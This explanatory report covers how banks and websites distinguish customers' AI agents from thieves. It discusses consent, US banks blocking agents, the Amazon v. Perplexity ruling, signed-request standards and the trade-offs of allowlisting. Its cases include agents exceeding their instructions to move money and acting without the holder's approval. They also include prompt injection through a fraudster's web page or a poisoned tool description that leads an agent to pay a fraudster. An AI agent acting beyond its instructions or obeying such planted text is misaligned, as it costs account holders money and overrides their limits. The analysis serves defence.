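1. The credentials are right, meaning that the password, security code or session cookie is valid.
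2. The account holder consents to the login.
3. The service permits this kind of access, here a login by an AI agent.
4. The account holder wants the action that follows, such as a payment.

When people did nearly all of their own logging in, the customer's consent to the login, the bank's permission, and the customer's consent to what happened afterwards were usually all present or all absent. With an agent, some can be present without the others. Mint's *US banks allegedly detect unauthorised AI agents accessing customer accounts* points out that a customer can allow an agent into an account without the bank permitting it. Consent to the login also doesn't cover everything the agent does afterwards. A customer might let an assistant review their finances without expecting it to move any money.

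The word "unauthorised" is confusing because it can mean that the account holder didn't consent to the login or that the service doesn't permit agents. Only the holder's consent determines whether a login is an account takeover.

### Five cases

Suppose a bank customer has a cloud agent pay a €180 electricity bill every month. The table shows that payment and four ways money could leave the account against the customer's wishes or without their knowledge.

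| Case | What happens | Credentials right? | Holder consents to login? | Bank permits agent logins? | Holder wants the payment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent does as told | It pays the bill | Yes | Yes | Depends on the bank | Yes |
| The agent exceeds its instructions | It also moves €2,000 to a savings account elsewhere | Yes | Yes | Depends on the bank | No |
| A web page misleads the agent | It pays €180 to a fraudster, because the page gave false bank details for the supplier | Yes | Yes | Depends on the bank | No |
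| A thief uses their own agent | The thief gives the same product a stolen password and has it send €2,000 | Yes | No | Depends on the bank | No |
| A thief takes over the owner's agent account | The thief signs in to the agent's provider as the owner and has the agent send €2,000 | Yes | No | Depends on the bank | No |

Two of the columns are the same in every case. The credentials are always correct, even in the last case, where the thief doesn't need the bank password because the agent's browser is still logged in. The bank's policy is also the same throughout, because it covers agents in general, regardless of who sent them. A bank that blocked every agent would stop both thieves, but it would also stop the electricity payment. The holder's consent and the holder's wishes do vary, but the bank can't observe either directly.

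The four answers are the same for an agent that exceeds its instructions and one that a web page has misled. But the two cases differ in who caused the payment, which affects what the bank should do next. If a fraudster's page misled the agent, it may have misled other customers' agents too, so the bank should look for more payments to the same account.

An agent misled by a stranger is also hard to classify. Its owner consented to the login, so an alert at that point would be a false alarm. But the stranger then decides where the owner's money goes, much as in an account takeover.

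A National Law Review list of banks' worries has counterparts to all four bad cases. It includes agents that exceed spending limits or change who receives a payment, fraudsters who influence an agent's payment instructions, fraud rings that use agents to work faster, and the theft of credentials held on the agent's side. The list doesn't show how often any of these has happened.

### What the bank and the provider can each see

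The next table assumes that the bank already knows the browser of the owner's agent and that this browser keeps its cookies.

| Case | What the bank sees at login | What the bank sees later | What the agent's provider could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent does as told | A known browser | The usual payee and amount | An instruction that matches the payment |
| The agent exceeds its instructions | A known browser | A new payee | No instruction to make the payment |
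| A web page misleads the agent | A known browser | A new payee, perhaps one that other customers' agents have also paid | Bank details that came from a web page |
| A thief uses their own agent | The same type of browser, but without the cookie | A new payee | A customer logging in to someone else's bank account |
| A thief takes over the owner's agent account | A known browser, or no login at all | A new payee | An unfamiliar device signing in to the owner's agent account |

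The first three cases look the same at login because nothing has gone wrong yet, so better login detection can't separate them. Only a check on the later payment could do that.

A thief who uses their own agent is easier to catch at login. That agent's browser has no cookie from an earlier login, which gives the bank a reason to send a code to the owner's phone, and the thief doesn't have the phone. The owner's agent has no cookie the first time it logs in either, so the bank has to rely on the code to tell the two apart. This fails if the thief can trick the owner into passing the code on.

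The hardest case for the bank is a thief who has taken over the owner's account with the agent provider. The payment comes from the right browser, with the right cookie and the agent's normal way of typing. The best evidence of the theft is the thief's login to the provider, perhaps from a new device in another country. Detecting that login is ordinary anomaly detection, but it happens at the provider, and the bank doesn't normally see the result. The theft can also do more damage than a stolen bank password, because the thief can reach every site where the agent is still logged in.

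If the agent's session at the bank has expired, the thief will need a new code from the owner. That should stop the theft, but an owner who is used to giving the agent codes may give the thief one too. If the agent normally asks for a code 20 times a month, the thief's request is one of 21 that look alike.

The bank could test the fourth fact directly by showing the owner the payee and the amount in its own app and waiting for them to confirm. This could expose all four bad cases, though probably not equally well. An unexpected transfer of €2,000 is easy to reject, but someone expecting to pay €180 for electricity may not notice that the money is going to a different account. The confirmation is also useless if the agent can give it, for instance because the bank sends its codes to an email account the agent can read.

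Patterns over many payments are less conclusive. The consultancy KPMG recommends watching for round-the-clock activity with bursts of small transactions that are unusual for the customer, but a legitimate agent that the customer has just started using could produce the same pattern. KPMG also recommends watching for one agent identity that quickly opens many accounts. This is more useful, but only if the identity belongs to a single customer of the agent's provider, and a label like ChatGPT Agent's is shared by many customers.

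A misled agent may show no unusual pattern. PYMNTS's *Banks Are Racing Into AI Faster Than Security Can Follow* describes an attack, documented by Microsoft, that puts misleading text in the description of a tool the agent uses. The agent then acts with its own valid credentials through an approved channel, and the result looks like routine work.

### Agents in American bank accounts

In September 2026 Meta unveiled Muse, a personal assistant that can carry out tasks for its users. The next month, several large US financial companies said publicly that they were keeping agents out of customer accounts.

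*Unvetted AI agents are accessing U.S. bank accounts* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 22 October, cites unnamed sources who said that major banks were detecting third-party agents inside customer accounts. The customers had generally given the agents their credentials and permission, although most banks require people to log in themselves. Some agents had also contacted call centres or appeared to act independently of their users' instructions. One bank executive said it was a struggle to tell agents apart, and to tell whether a customer had authorised an agent or the agent had "gone rogue" and got into the account.

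Later reports support only part of this. Reuters confirmed through two people that major banks were blocking agents, according to IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts*, but the claims about agents acting beyond their instructions came from Axios alone. Mills then told CBS News that the agents had largely followed their users' instructions and weren't hacking or draining accounts. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* gives one example of an agent acting without first asking the account holder, when it called a bank with a complaint. As of late October, Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* found no confirmed reports of customers losing money.

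Morgan Stanley, which Axios named among the banks trying to contain the risk, told the outlet it hadn't observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms". Depending on what the bank means by "rogue", customers may still have sent their own agents there. The statement is also weaker evidence if Morgan Stanley has the trouble the unnamed executive described, because rogue agents could then have accessed its platforms without the bank recognising them.

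Reports seem to disagree about whether banks can detect agents. According to National Law Review, a bank's systems can't distinguish an agent using a customer's password from the customer. But NDTV's *Top US Banks Block AI Agents As Bots Access Customer Accounts* reports that a banking source told Reuters banks typically flag and block such transactions. Both may be partly right, because a bank can recognise and block many agents without knowing which belonged to thieves.

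Charles Schwab, a large brokerage, gave the only figures. Its chief executive, Rick Wurster, told Bloomberg on 16 October that it blocks unauthorised agents 10 to 20 times a week, according to National Law Review. In a speech on 28 October, he spoke of "30, 40, 50" login attempts a week by a particular agent (Cohen, 2026, *Schwab CEO says firm is blocking rogue AI agents from client accounts*). This could be a real increase, but the two figures may not measure the same thing, because National Law Review describes the first as attempts to move money, while the second is for a single agent's logins.

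Wurster takes the small numbers as a sign that few clients want to hand their credentials to an agent. That may be true, but Schwab can count only the agents it recognises. Twenty blocks a week would mean about 22 attempts if it recognised nine out of ten agents, but 400 if it recognised one in twenty. The figures also don't show how many of the blocked agents had the account holder's consent, so they can't be used to calculate a false alarm rate.

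David Sacks, the White House AI czar, responded to Axios by distinguishing "user-authorized agents" from "true unauthorized/rogue agents that could constitute cyberattacks". He thought most of the reported activity was of the first kind, which might break a bank's terms but was in no way a cyberattack. This correction is useful because it separates the customer's consent from the bank's permission. The banking source similarly told Reuters that transactions can't be deemed unauthorised if the customer shared the credentials.

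However, Sacks's distinction doesn't cover an agent misled by a fraudster's web page, because that agent is both user-authorised and part of an attack. It also doesn't help a bank decide what to do at login, when an authorised agent and a thief's agent can look identical. In the same post, Sacks seems to accept some of this by calling full access with a user's credentials "a different risk category" and suggesting that agents be allowed only to view accounts.

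### Refusals and new terms

JPMorgan Chase and Citigroup refuse logins by outside agents. Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan's chief executive, said on 13 October that outside agents were "just too risky for clients and for JPMorgan", and a spokeswoman confirmed that the bank doesn't let third parties obtain customers' credentials and log in for them. Citi said three days later that third-party agents may not log in to customers' accounts or make transactions directly on its platforms. Both banks still allow some read-only data connections.

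Wells Fargo didn't ban agents outright. National Law Review summarises its new online access terms, in force since 24 November 2026, as follows:

- Customers use AI agents at their own risk.
- The bank treats every transaction that an agent initiates as authorised by the customer.
- The bank has no duty to monitor what agents do.
- It can limit or end an agent's access at any time.

JPMorgan is combining its refusal with a similar rule. Under an agreement that takes effect on 1 January 2027, a customer who gives an agent access authorises everything it does, and Chase will treat its instructions as the customer's own. A customer whose agent gets past the block could therefore be both in breach of the bank's rules and responsible for any payment the agent makes.

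These terms treat consent to the login as approval of every later payment. In the electricity example, the customer would bear the loss if the agent exceeded its instructions or a web page misled it. The law may not allow this in every case. According to National Law Review, regulators have privately welcomed the banks' restrictions but indicated that the rules on authorisation and liability may need clarifying.

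The clause "every transaction that an agent initiates", taken literally, would include a theft by someone else's agent. It is presumably meant for agents that the customer chose to use, but the bank's records may not show whose agent made a disputed payment. A customer who has never used an agent could at least say so, but one who uses the same product as the thief would have a harder time proving that the payment wasn't theirs.

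Besides security, banks have a financial reason to keep agents out. An agent could automatically move a customer's savings to wherever they earn the most interest. National Law Review cites average interest of about 0.1% on checking accounts, compared with 3.3% to 5% elsewhere. By one estimate, banks could lose $47 billion a year. The security concerns may still be valid, but this financial motive is a reason to want better evidence than anonymous descriptions of agents going rogue.

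Robinhood, another brokerage, was more permissive. It announced in May that customers could connect third-party agents to trade shares and make card purchases without approving each transaction. American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* reports that these accounts keep the agent's funds separate, set limits and include a kill switch, though the customer still bears the risk. Such limits work even when nobody knows which of the five cases has occurred. An agent with access to only €200 can't send €2,000, whether the attempt originated with the agent, a web page or a thief.

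### Amazon v. Perplexity

A dispute over whether a customer's consent is enough when the service refuses has reached a US appeals court. Perplexity, an AI company, makes the Comet browser, whose built-in agent can shop on Amazon for a logged-in user. Amazon told Perplexity to keep the agent off its site, then sued in November 2025, mainly under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). This federal anti-hacking law prohibits, among other things, intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and obtaining information from it.

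In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction to keep Comet's agent off Amazon while the case was being decided. She found strong evidence that Perplexity accessed accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". In terms of the four facts, the holder consented but the service didn't permit the access. The injunction never took effect because the courts put it on hold during Perplexity's appeal (Ballard Spahr, 2026).

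On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, overturned the injunction. Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, wrote for a panel of three judges that Amazon was unlikely to prove that Perplexity had accessed its computers at all. The reasoning has four steps:

1. To "access" a computer under the CFAA is to enter the system or part of it, which follows an earlier Supreme Court decision.
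2. Comet runs on the user's own computer. Its agent sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions from them, but only the user's browser communicates with Amazon.
3. The law applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or an organisation. The agent is a tool, so it can't be the one accessing Amazon.
4. The user is therefore the one who accesses Amazon, with the agent's help.

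Amazon's best counterargument was that Perplexity's servers decide where the agent clicks. That makes Comet different from an ordinary browser that fills in a saved address, and arguably makes the agent's actions Perplexity's. The panel accepted that no earlier case was a close match. But the CFAA is mainly a criminal law, and courts resolve real ambiguities in criminal laws in the defendant's favour. Smith also worried that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary users to prosecution for helping Perplexity gain access.

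Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, arguing that the decision had weakened website owners' ability to set terms for "potentially destructive AI agents". The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The lawsuit can continue because the August ruling concerned only the injunction.

### What the ruling leaves open

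The panel ruled only on access and didn't decide whether a customer's consent can override a website's refusal. An older Ninth Circuit case suggests that it sometimes can't. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the court held a company liable under the CFAA for continuing to send messages through its users' Facebook accounts after Facebook had told it to stop, even though the users had consented. Smith distinguished that case partly because the court had assumed, without discussion, that the company accessed Facebook's computers.

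The legal outcome could therefore be different for cloud agents, because the computer that connects to the website isn't the user's. A second National Law Review article lists this among the facts that might change the outcome, along with a provider that controls the credentials and an agent that gets around technical restrictions. If it does, the legal protection is clearest for local agents, which location and device checks are also least likely to detect.

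The panel also didn't decide whether an agent has to identify itself or whether its provider may disguise it. Perplexity had chosen not to use a user-agent string that would have revealed when its agent was active and let Amazon block it. The companies still disagree about whether Perplexity knowingly changed the string after Amazon first identified and blocked the agent. The panel mentioned this dispute in a footnote but didn't resolve it.

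The ruling does not require websites to let agents in. National Law Review reports that Amazon has put technical blocks on Meta's Muse, and the banks announced their refusals two months after the decision. Smith also noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users. But those terms bind Amazon's customers, and a shop may be reluctant to punish its customers for using a different browser. To enforce the terms, Amazon would also need to know when an agent is active, but Comet connects from the customer's own computer and network address.

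## Ways for a service to recognise an approved agent

So far, services have had to infer from indirect signs whether an agent is acting and for whom. An agent can also identify itself, but this helps only if the service can verify the claim. The table's last column assumes that a thief has the owner's password and uses an agent from the same provider as the owner's.

| Method | What it shows | Can it separate the owner's agent from the thief's? |
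|---|---|---|
| Declared name | Nothing the service can check | No |
| Listed address | The network | No |
| Signed request | The provider | No |
| Hashed user ID | The provider's customer, under a pseudonym | Yes, once the service has linked the ID to the account |
| Separate agent identity or delegated token | Which agent acts for which user, and with what permissions | Yes, unless the thief steals the token or takes over the owner's agent account |

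### Declared names and listed addresses

An agent can give its name in the user-agent string, but any other program can give the same name. Honest agents may also have a reason to leave their names out. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) points out that an agent built on Chromium may want to look like ordinary Chromium so that pages display properly. A declared name is a poor reason to let an agent in, but it is still useful for turning agents away, because few visitors would pretend to be a bot that the site blocks.

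Network addresses are harder to fake, because a visitor has to receive the server's replies. A provider can publish the addresses its agents use, and a site can check visitors against the list. But providers often rent machines from a cloud company that owns the addresses, so a site may have little evidence linking the list to the provider. Meunier and Major note that dedicated addresses are expensive to buy and may have a bad reputation from earlier use. Akamai's *Bot Management for the Agentic Era* recommends identifying known bots by at least two factors.

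### Trusted locations

Microsoft's *Conditional Access* describes how an employer's administrator can enter IP address ranges in Microsoft Entra as a "named location" and mark it as trusted. Entra ID Protection then lowers the sign-in risk for users who log in from there, though Microsoft doesn't publish by how much. The employer can also exclude trusted locations from its own access rules, for example by asking for a second factor only when people are away from the office. Either effect could let an agent that logs in from a trusted location avoid a step-up check.

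Microsoft gives office networks and company VPNs as typical named locations. An employer could also list an agent provider's addresses, since Entra allows 195 named locations with up to 2,000 address ranges each. Keeping the list current would be difficult. Microsoft calls this "nearly impossible" for cloud proxies and VPNs, and a cloud agent's provider may add or replace machines just as often. The provider can't solve this by passing on the user's home address, because Entra ignores the header that proxies use for that purpose, which anyone could fill with a false address.

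The network access control vendor Portnox, for example, tells customers in *How to avoid impossible travel alerts in Entra ID* to mark its IP addresses as trusted. When a user approves a login in Portnox's app, the approval can reach Entra from a server far from the user, which can trigger an alert. For the United States, the addresses to trust are two single addresses and a block of eight.

Trusting a service's IP addresses is a fairly small exemption when the service has a narrow job. But a cloud agent uses its addresses for whatever its customers ask it to do, and a thief can be one of those customers. An employer that trusted those addresses would lower the risk score for the thief's agent too.

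### How a signed request works

A service can also recognise an agent by checking a cryptographic signature on its requests instead of a list of addresses. Web Bot Auth is a newer protocol for bots and AI agents that builds on RFC 9421, the general standard for signing web messages. It uses a private key to create signatures and a public key that can only check them.

1. The provider publishes its public key in a directory at a standard location on its own website.
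2. Before the agent sends a request, it uses the private key to sign parts of it. These include at least the name of the site it is visiting and the location of the key directory, along with the times when the signature was made and when it expires.
3. The agent sends the request with three extra headers, which contain the signature, a list of what it covers, and the location of the directory.
4. The site fetches the public key from the directory, or uses a copy it stored earlier.
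5. The site uses the key to check the signature against the request. The check fails if someone has changed a signed part, used a different key or let the signature expire.

Many sites leave the last two steps to the company that filters their traffic. OpenAI says that Akamai, Cloudflare, HUMAN and Vercel automatically verify the signatures of ChatGPT's cloud browser.

The signature covers the site's name, so a shop that receives one can't reuse it at a bank. However, the minimum signature doesn't cover the page or the content of the request, so a copy of one made for a shop's home page would also be valid for the shop's login page until it expired. The draft recommends a lifetime of no more than 24 hours. An agent can limit this reuse by also signing the page's path and a digest of the content, but the draft doesn't require either. A bank could ask for a new signature that includes a one-time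 value and refuse to accept the same value twice.

The protocol also has no way to revoke a stolen key. The provider can remove the key from its directory, but a site with a stored copy will keep accepting it until the copy expires. In the draft's example directory, expiry takes up to a day.

If a site can't reach the directory and has no stored key, it can't verify the signature. Meunier and Major recommend treating such a request as "unverified" rather than invalid, and leaving it to the site's usual bot checks. An outage at the provider could therefore cause sites to treat all its agents as unknown visitors at about the same time.

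### A thief's agent has a valid signature too

A valid signature proves that the sender had a private key matching the public key in the directory. If the directory is on OpenAI's website, the request almost certainly came from OpenAI's systems. But a fraudster could register a website, publish a key there and sign every request correctly, so the service still has to decide which providers it trusts.

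Even a trusted provider's signature doesn't identify the customer. If an account holder and a thief both send ChatGPT's cloud browser to the same bank, both browsers' requests will have valid signatures, so the bank can't use them to tell the account holder from the thief.

This limit is deliberate. The charter of the *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* working group puts authenticating the end user out of scope. The group is part of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Meunier and Major also advise against keys tied to individual people, because websites could use them for tracking.

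Sometimes one company runs the agent and another runs the remote browser. The draft includes an example in which the agent and the browser both sign the same request. The second signature shows that the browser passed on a request the agent had signed, but not that the agent had authorised the browser to act for it. The draft leaves delegation to a future specification.

Signed requests also suit cloud agents better than local ones. A cloud agent's provider can keep its private key on its own servers, but a browser extension would have to either store a key on the customer's computer, where the customer could copy it, or contact the provider for every signature. Requests from local agents may therefore remain unsigned more often.

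### An unfinished standard

Web Bot Auth is still a draft, though it is meant to become a formal standard. The IETF working group adopted Meunier and Major's text on 1 September 2026. The group had planned to submit a specification for approval in April and operational guidance in August, so the work is behind schedule. The current version expires on 5 March 2027 unless a new one replaces it.

Some of the delay may reflect disagreement about whether the web needs such a standard. Minutes of a meeting in Montréal (IETF, 2025) record several objections. Eric Rescorla didn't want to "kill anonymous browsing" and preferred to focus on protecting sites from bots that generate heavy traffic. Alissa Cooper thought a bot's identity was a poor proxy for its behaviour. Daniel Gillmor pointed out that a consumer organisation's bot can't check what prices an anonymous shopper would see if it has to identify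 itself. He also feared that the main effect would be "a fast lane for well-resourced providers". One of the chairs conceded that they had perhaps "jumped the gun".

Rescorla and Barnes (2026), in *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, propose an alternative in which an independent organisation would vet each bot and give it a credential. The bot could then prove to a website that it had passed the vetting without revealing which bot it was. The site could limit how many requests each bot makes, but it couldn't allow or block a particular bot or audit its behaviour. They acknowledge that this would make some misuse harder to spot, including automated attempts to log in with leaked passwords.

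That is a serious drawback for a login page. A provider's name lets a bank notice when thousands of failed logins come through one provider and ask that provider to investigate, though it doesn't separate the provider's honest customers from thieves. The anonymous scheme seems more suitable for public pages, where the site has no account to protect.

Adoption of signed requests is also partial. Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* says that only some of its agents use the protocol, and that Google doesn't sign every request from those agents. It advises sites to keep checking addresses and user-agent strings as well. A site that refused every unsigned agent request would therefore block some genuine requests from Google's agents.

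Google also suggests that a site that needs to respond quickly can answer a request before checking its signature, then penalise the sender's later requests if the check fails. This is reasonable for serving a news article, but for a login the check would come too late because the session would already be open.

### Admission past the bot filter

On its allowlisting page, as of late November 2026, OpenAI encourages partner sites to admit verified ChatGPT cloud-browser traffic to their "sign-in and checkout flows". This advice appears in the instructions for HUMAN's products, so OpenAI may not mean it for every site. A service that follows it can let an agent open the sign-in page and still demand a code from the account holder's phone, because OpenAI doesn't ask sites to accept the login itself.

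Bot filters and login-risk scores are separate checks, and most products change only one of them.

| Product and setting | Effect on the bot filter or firewall | Effect on the login-risk score |
|---|---|---|
| Akamai, "Allow" for ChatGPT Agent | Lets the agent through | None described |
| Cloudflare, "Allow" under Personal Agents | Lets the agent through | None described |
| Cloudflare, custom firewall rule | Lets the agent through, and may skip other rules | None described |
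| HUMAN Sightline, "Allow" for ChatGPT Agent | Lets the agent through | None described |
| HUMAN AgenticTrust | Controls what the agent has permission to do | None described |
| Vercel, no setting needed | Recognises the agent by default | None described |
| Microsoft Entra, trusted location | None | Lowers the user's score |
| Microsoft Entra Agent ID | None | Gives the agent its own risk level |

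A valid signature doesn't guarantee that a service will let an agent in. According to Akamai's *Redefine Trust with Web Bot Authentication*, the customer chooses whether to allow, challenge, delay or block a bot after Akamai has verified it.

The distinction matters for both kinds of error. If a shop follows OpenAI's instructions for Akamai, the cloud browser should no longer fail the bot filter, which could remove some of the obstacles that reviewers met in the ChatGPT Work trials. But if the shop also scores logins by network and browser, the agent's first login still looks as unfamiliar as before. In the invented example from the first section, the agent's login and a thief's would both still score 40 and lead to a step-up check.

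By contrast, a trusted location lowers the risk Entra assigns to a login but doesn't affect bot filters on other websites. An employer that wants agents to work everywhere might be tempted to set up both exemptions, even though only the trusted location directly weakens the check for stolen accounts.

A site could feed the "verified agent" label into its login-risk score, though OpenAI's instructions don't call for this. It would be safer to use the label only to explain why a login comes from a data centre, while still treating the customer behind the login as unknown.

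### Identifying the customer behind the agent

A service that wants to recognise one customer's agent needs more than the provider's name. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes agents as intermediaries that act for millions of people, while websites see only the agent. Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, reports that sites can now act on a single account behind a shared agent by using a "Hashed User ID". A hash is a code computed from another value, here presumably the customer's account with the agent's provider. The same value always produces the same code, but a good hash is very hard to reverse.

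A bank could use such an ID much as it uses a cookie. At the agent's first login, the bank would send a code to the account holder's phone and then record the ID. If a thief later sent the same provider's agent to the account, the ID would be different, and the bank could ask for another code. Unlike a cookie, the ID could still work for an agent that starts every task in a fresh browser.

The ID identifies a customer of the agent's provider, but it doesn't by itself show that this customer owns the bank account. It also fails if the thief has taken over the owner's account with the provider, because the ID would then be correct. If a provider sent the same ID to every website, the sites could combine their records of one person. A different ID for each site would avoid this.

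According to Rijo, a new coalition is taking agent identity to the IETF but hasn't named its members. It is therefore too early to say how many providers will support a shared method.

Two payment schemes also attach information about the user to the agent's requests. Skyfire's KYAPay sends a token with each request that is meant to show who is acting, for whom, and with what authority to pay. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol combines signed requests with tokens that give the merchant information about the customer's identity and payment. Akamai warns that both will take time to introduce and need investment from everyone involved. Both schemes also reveal more about the customer than a provider's signature does. Shops usually need the buyer's details anyway, but the extra information is unnecessary on a site that only shows opening hours.

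### Agents with their own identity and baseline

An employer can give an agent its own identity instead of sharing a person's login with it. Microsoft Entra Agent ID, which was generally available by June 2026, provides these identities for agents in an organisation. An agent can work on its own or on behalf of a user, and administrators can set different access rules for each case. Microsoft requires each agent to have a human sponsor who is responsible for it, and lets employers give the agent permissions that expire.

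Giving the agent a separate identity keeps its logins out of the owner's history. In the earlier invented example, the agent had made half of the account's recorded logins, and a thief's login through the same provider's agent scored 0.0008. If the agent had its own identity, a thief's login with the owner's password through that provider would score 40 again, and the service would ask for more proof. An administrator who suspected the agent could also disable it without locking out the employee.

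The agent also gets its own baseline. Instead of asking whether the agent types like its owner, Entra ID Protection can ask whether it behaves as it usually does. Microsoft lists six reasons for marking an agent as risky:

| Detection | What causes it |
|---|---|
| Unfamiliar resource access | The agent tries to reach something it doesn't usually use |
| Sign-in spike | It signs in more often than usual |
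| Failed access attempt | It tries and fails to reach something it isn't authorised to use |
| Sign-in by risky user | It signs in on behalf of a user whom Entra already considers risky |
| Confirmed compromised | An administrator reports that someone has taken over the agent |
| Microsoft threat intelligence | Its activity matches a known pattern of attack |

Some of these detections could help with problems that login checks miss. An agent that has exceeded its instructions, or that a web page has misled, may try to open files it has never needed. But an agent working as intended on a new assignment may do the same. An agent that normally signs in once a day could also set off the sign-in spike detection if its user gave it ten tasks that each needed a login. Microsoft doesn't publish thresholds or false alarm rates for any of the six.

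A false alarm about the user could also spread to the agent. Suppose an employee signs in to a work account through ChatGPT's cloud browser, and Entra marks the employee as risky because of the unfamiliar device. If a separate, enrolled agent then signs in on the employee's behalf, Entra may mark it as risky too.

All six detections run after the event. An employer can block agents that Entra has marked as high risk, but the first suspicious sign-in will usually have succeeded before Entra marks the agent.

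The detections cover only agents that use Entra Agent ID. These can include agents built on other companies' platforms, such as Amazon's and Google's clouds, but someone has to enrol them first. An employee who types a work password into a consumer agent's sign-in form hasn't enrolled the agent, so Entra will compare that login with the employee's own habits. The system also doesn't help a bank or shop recognise its customers' agents.

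Cost may limit adoption too. Microsoft still labelled the agent detections a preview in June 2026. That month, Microsoft's *New service plans for Conditional Access and ID Protection for agents* (2026) announced a worldwide release between early July and early August and said customers would need Agent 365 or Microsoft 365 E7 licences. Microsoft's documentation, however, lists the cheaper Microsoft 365 E5 or Entra ID P2 as sufficient for the detections, so employers would need to check which licence they need before relying on them.

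### Delegated tokens and read-only connections

Consumer services can do something similar with the OAuth connections described in the first section, which give the agent's provider a token instead of the password. When the agent presents the token, the service can look up which customer approved it, which application it is for, and what it allows. There is no new browser login for the anomaly detection system to score.

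The bank's token is the strongest evidence of consent among the methods here, because the bank obtained the customer's approval itself. A thief who has only the password would still have to pass the bank's checks to approve a new connection. The customer can also cancel the token without changing the password or logging out on other devices.

However, an ordinary token works for whoever holds it. If a thief steals it from the provider, or takes over the customer's account there, the bank will see a valid token with the right permissions. A fraudster might also persuade the customer to approve a malicious application. The approval page can help if it clearly names the application and its permissions, and the customer reads it.

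A read-only connection limits the damage in all of these cases because the agent can see balances and transactions but can't make a payment. In the earlier example of the €180 electricity bill, none of the four kinds of misuse could move money through such a connection. The agent couldn't pay the bill either, but it could tell the customer that the bill was due, and the customer could pay it in the bank's own app.

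Read-only access still reduces privacy, because a list of transactions can reveal someone's health problems, politics or relationships. The connection may also keep supplying data long after the customer stops using the agent, unless the token expires or the customer cancels it.

A site that offers such a connection still needs login checks, because the connection may not include the function the customer wants. The customer may then give the agent the password, and the site must again decide whether to trust an unfamiliar browser.

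### Who decides which agents get in

Any method that lets a service recognise an agent also makes that agent easier to exclude. A bank that offers data connections chooses which providers can use them, and JPMorgan and Citi already allow some read-only access but ban agent logins. A bank that offers its own assistant has a commercial reason to refuse a competitor's, in addition to the savings it could lose.

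Signing has the same drawback for providers. It may get an agent past more bot filters, but it also gives a shop a reliable way to block that agent. Perplexity chose not to declare when its agent was active on Amazon, and a signature would have been even easier for Amazon to act on than a declaration. Providers will probably be more willing to sign if sites give signed agents access in return.

Companies that handle web traffic also have considerable influence. Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) reports that more than half of the traffic reaching sites on its network is now automated. Cloudflare offers site owners tools to choose which visitors to admit and to charge for access. Its *Your site, your rules* (2026) introduced separate controls for search, agent and training bots. Since 15 September, Cloudflare has blocked agents by default from pages with advertisements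 on all newly added domains. Its agent category includes Gemini or Claude controlling Chrome. Site owners can change the setting, but many people never change a default.

Login pages seldom have advertisements, so this default may not affect logins directly, but it could still stop an agent before it reaches the login page, for example on a shop's home page. The Web Bot Auth draft has two authors. One works for Cloudflare, which also verifies the signatures, sets the defaults and sells the filtering. The other works for Google, which runs agents of its own. These interests don't make the standard a bad one, but a small agent provider has to win acceptance from companies like these before its signature is of much use.

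## Whether exempting agents hides real account takeovers

A service that can recognise an agent still has to decide which checks the agent may skip. Allowlisting, or exempting a named source of traffic from some or all checks, stops many of the false alarms that customers' agents cause. The argument against it has three premises:

1. Intruders can log in through the exempted agent or network.
2. The exemption removes a check that would have caught them.
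3. No other check makes up for the loss.

If all three conditions hold, more account takeovers go undetected. Nobody seems to have published takeover figures from before and after a service exempted AI agents, so the evidence comes from older exemptions and calculations.

### A million logins a day

As an example with invented figures, suppose a service receives a million logins a day. Customers' agents make 50,000 of them, intruders make 100, and people logging in to their own accounts make the rest. The login check raises an alert on 1% of the people's logins, 60% of the agents' and 80% of the intruders'.

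| | False alarms | Takeovers caught | Share of alerts that are takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exemption | About 39,500 | 80 | 1 in 495 |
| Agents exempt, 5 intruders use the exempt route | About 9,500 | 76 | 1 in 126 |
| Agents exempt, 60 intruders use the exempt route | About 9,500 | 32 | 1 in 298 |

The exemption removes 30,000 false alarms a day whatever the intruders do, but it also makes the service miss between 4 and 48 more takeovers, depending on how many intruders use the exempt route. The last column could mislead a security team, because the share of alerts that are real rises even when 60 intruders use that route. The service then catches 60% fewer takeovers, but a team that judged the exemption by the accuracy of the alerts would think it had worked.

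The value of the exemption also depends on what an interruption costs. In the first section's invented example, a takeover did €500 of damage and typing in a code cost the user ten cents. Skipping 30,000 checks then saves €3,000 a day, which equals the damage from six missed takeovers. The exemption is slightly better than having no exemption with 5 intruders on the exempt route and much worse with 60. But if stopping an unattended agent costs its user €1 instead, the saving is €30,000 and the exemption comes out ahead even with 60, though the people whose accounts were stolen might not agree with that calculation.

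### Do intruders look for the exempt route?

The best-measured case of attackers using an exempt route involves old email software. Protocols such as POP and IMAP, part of what Microsoft calls "legacy authentication", don't support a second factor. An organisation that required a code at its normal login but left these protocols on had in effect exempted old mail programs. *New tools to block legacy authentication in your organization* (Weinert, 2020) reports that attackers used legacy authentication for more than 97% of credential stuffing, which means trying leaked passwords, and more than 99% of password spraying, which means trying common passwords on many accounts.

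If intruders favoured an exempt agent as strongly, 97 of the 100 in the example would use it, and the service would catch two or three of the 100. That is probably too pessimistic. A simple program can try passwords through an old mail protocol without loading a web page, but an agent has to open a browser and fill in a form, which is slow and costs money. Weinert's percentages also count attempts, most of which presumably failed.

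Weinert adds that organisations that had disabled legacy authentication had 67% fewer compromised accounts than those that hadn't. Some of that difference may be due to generally better security at the organisations that disabled it. It still suggests that many attackers either didn't switch to another route when the easy one closed or failed when they tried.

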